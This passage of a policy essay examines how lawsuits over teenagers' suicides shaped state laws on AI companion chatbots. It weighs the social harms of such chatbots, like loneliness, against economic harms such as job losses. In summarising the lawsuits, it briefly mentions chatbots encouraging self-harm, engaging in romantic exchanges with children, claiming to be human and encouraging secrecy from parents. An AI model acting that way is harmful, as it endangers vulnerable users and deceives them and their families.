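Politicians often justified these laws by citing individual teenagers. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (Education Week, 2026) includes a photograph of his mother holding his picture at an event for the new laws. In New York, the sponsor Alex Bores said lawmakers had to prevent deaths like Adam's (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*), and Governor Kathy Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). Several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit over another boy's suicide (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

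The content of the laws also suggests that the families' lawsuits shaped them. The laws deal with suicide, romantic exchanges with children, chatbots' claims to be human and secrecy from parents, all of which feature in the lawsuits. Lawmakers working from surveys might have chosen other priorities, such as adults who use a chatbot because they have nobody else.

Psychologists call the tendency to respond more strongly to a named individual than to statistics the identifiable victim effect. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to a charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions. But a large replication published in 2023 found no such effect. Both studies measured small donations, so their results may not apply to legislators, who have to consider lobbyists, courts and voters.

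Sad stories were not enough to make every bill law. In October 2025, when both boys' deaths were already widely known, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Legislators had also spent years arguing about social media and had proposals ready to adapt. New York's second law, for example, builds on an earlier one about addictive feeds. Politicians who already wanted to regulate chatbots may have used Adam's name because it would persuade others.

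The deaths probably influenced the timing and content of the laws more than any statistic did, but the evidence is circumstantial. Researchers could test this by checking whether bills became more likely in states where a local family had gone public than in similar states where none had. They could also randomly assign legislators' offices to receive either a family's story or survey results, and compare the replies.

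### The case for paying less attention

The gap in attention may be justified if social effects matter less than economic and geopolitical ones. The trials found little or no average change in loneliness over a few weeks of chatbot use. Even JCOTS, which recommends legislation, says there is little evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across the population. A war over Taiwan's chip factories or a sudden loss of millions of jobs would do obvious and enormous damage, so a small chance of either could deserve more attention than a small average change in loneliness.

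Earlier alarms about new media are also a reason for caution. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham persuaded many Americans that comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and a historian later found that he had distorted his evidence. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns of another moral panic. Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund.

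Ambrose's report favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, but criticises bills that copy age checks and blanket bans from social media policy. Attention can lead to bad laws. A ban could take a chatbot away from a teenager who has found it useful for practising conversations, and notifying a parent could endanger a child whose parent is abusive. Adam's Law makes an exception where notification would put the child at risk of serious harm, but a company would have to recognise that risk from the chat.

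But past panics are weak evidence about chatbots, because some early alarms about products turn out to be right. The psychologist Amy Orben has described how each new technology sets off a similar cycle of panic, and she points out that research usually arrives too late to guide policy. JCOTS quotes her and J. Nathan Matias as writing that companies have used the difficulty of reaching scientific answers "to delay accountability". Uncertainty is therefore a reason to collect better evidence, which requires some attention.

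### The case for paying more

A small average effect can add up if enough people experience it. Suppose using AI makes each of 100 million people 0.1 standard deviations lonelier, about the size of the change when regular ChatGPT users took a two-week break. In a 2009 review of more than 300 studies, the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser found that unemployed people were about 0.5 standard deviations more distressed than employed people. If such effects can be added across people, the total loneliness would equal the distress from 20 million lost jobs (100 million × 0.1 ÷ 0.5).

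That sum is questionable because loneliness and distress are different things, unemployment also costs people their income, and the effect of giving up AI may differ in size from the effect of adopting it. Many people would also say that one person's serious distress is worse than five people's slight loneliness. But people who reject the sum need another way to compare common small harms with rare large ones, and newspapers and legislatures seldom explain how they make that comparison.

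Severe cases may justify action whatever the average effect is. JCOTS cites British research on social media that found only a small, uncertain average link with teenagers' wellbeing, yet concluded that extreme harm to some children still called for a response. Governments have regulated other unsafe products because of individual cases. With AI companions, however, nobody knows how many of the severe cases would have happened without them.

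In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, pointed out that by the time people understand a technology's effects, it is much harder to change than it was at first. American states began passing laws specifically about social media only in recent years, long after most teenagers had joined. Habits of turning to AI for company or help could also become hard to reverse, because one person cannot easily restore the custom of asking neighbours for favours if everyone else has dropped it. This is still conjecture, and many of the Character.AI users surveyed stopped within a year.

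These arguments make a better case for more research and stronger protection for people at risk than for giving loneliness as much attention as employment. A national survey or a requirement to share data with researchers would cost little compared with what governments spend on AI, and could be useful whichever side is right.

### When economic harm is neglected too

Some researchers think economic harm is the neglected subject. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that AI safety researchers concentrate on misuse, manipulation and existential risk and pay too little attention to jobs and inequality. They cite research in which postings for online writing and coding work fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. They want more support for displaced workers and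 payment for people whose work is used to train AI.

Their paper is an argument and does not measure how much research covers each subject, so it cannot show how large the neglect is. It is also about AI safety research, not news coverage, where job losses are prominent. But it is consistent with the federal documents, few of which mention harm to workers. Governments and companies may talk constantly about growth, investment and competition while doing little for people who lose their jobs. In that case, the economy gets more attention than loneliness, but displaced workers are neglected along with lonely people.

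Some of the people who lose work to AI are also people who use AI companions. Paul and Moser's review included studies that followed people over time, and these indicated that unemployment causes some of the distress seen in unemployed people. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied an Austrian village after its factory closed around 1930, argued that work provides regular social contact and a daily structure as well as a wage. An illustrator who loses her clients to an image generator may start talking to a chatbot for company. Employment statistics would record only her lost work, and a survey of companion users might record only her loneliness.

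Business events can also have social consequences. Character.AI's maker is in bankruptcy, and in October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company holds users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships. The attorneys general want any sale to protect that data, and they fear that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on what children can do on its service.
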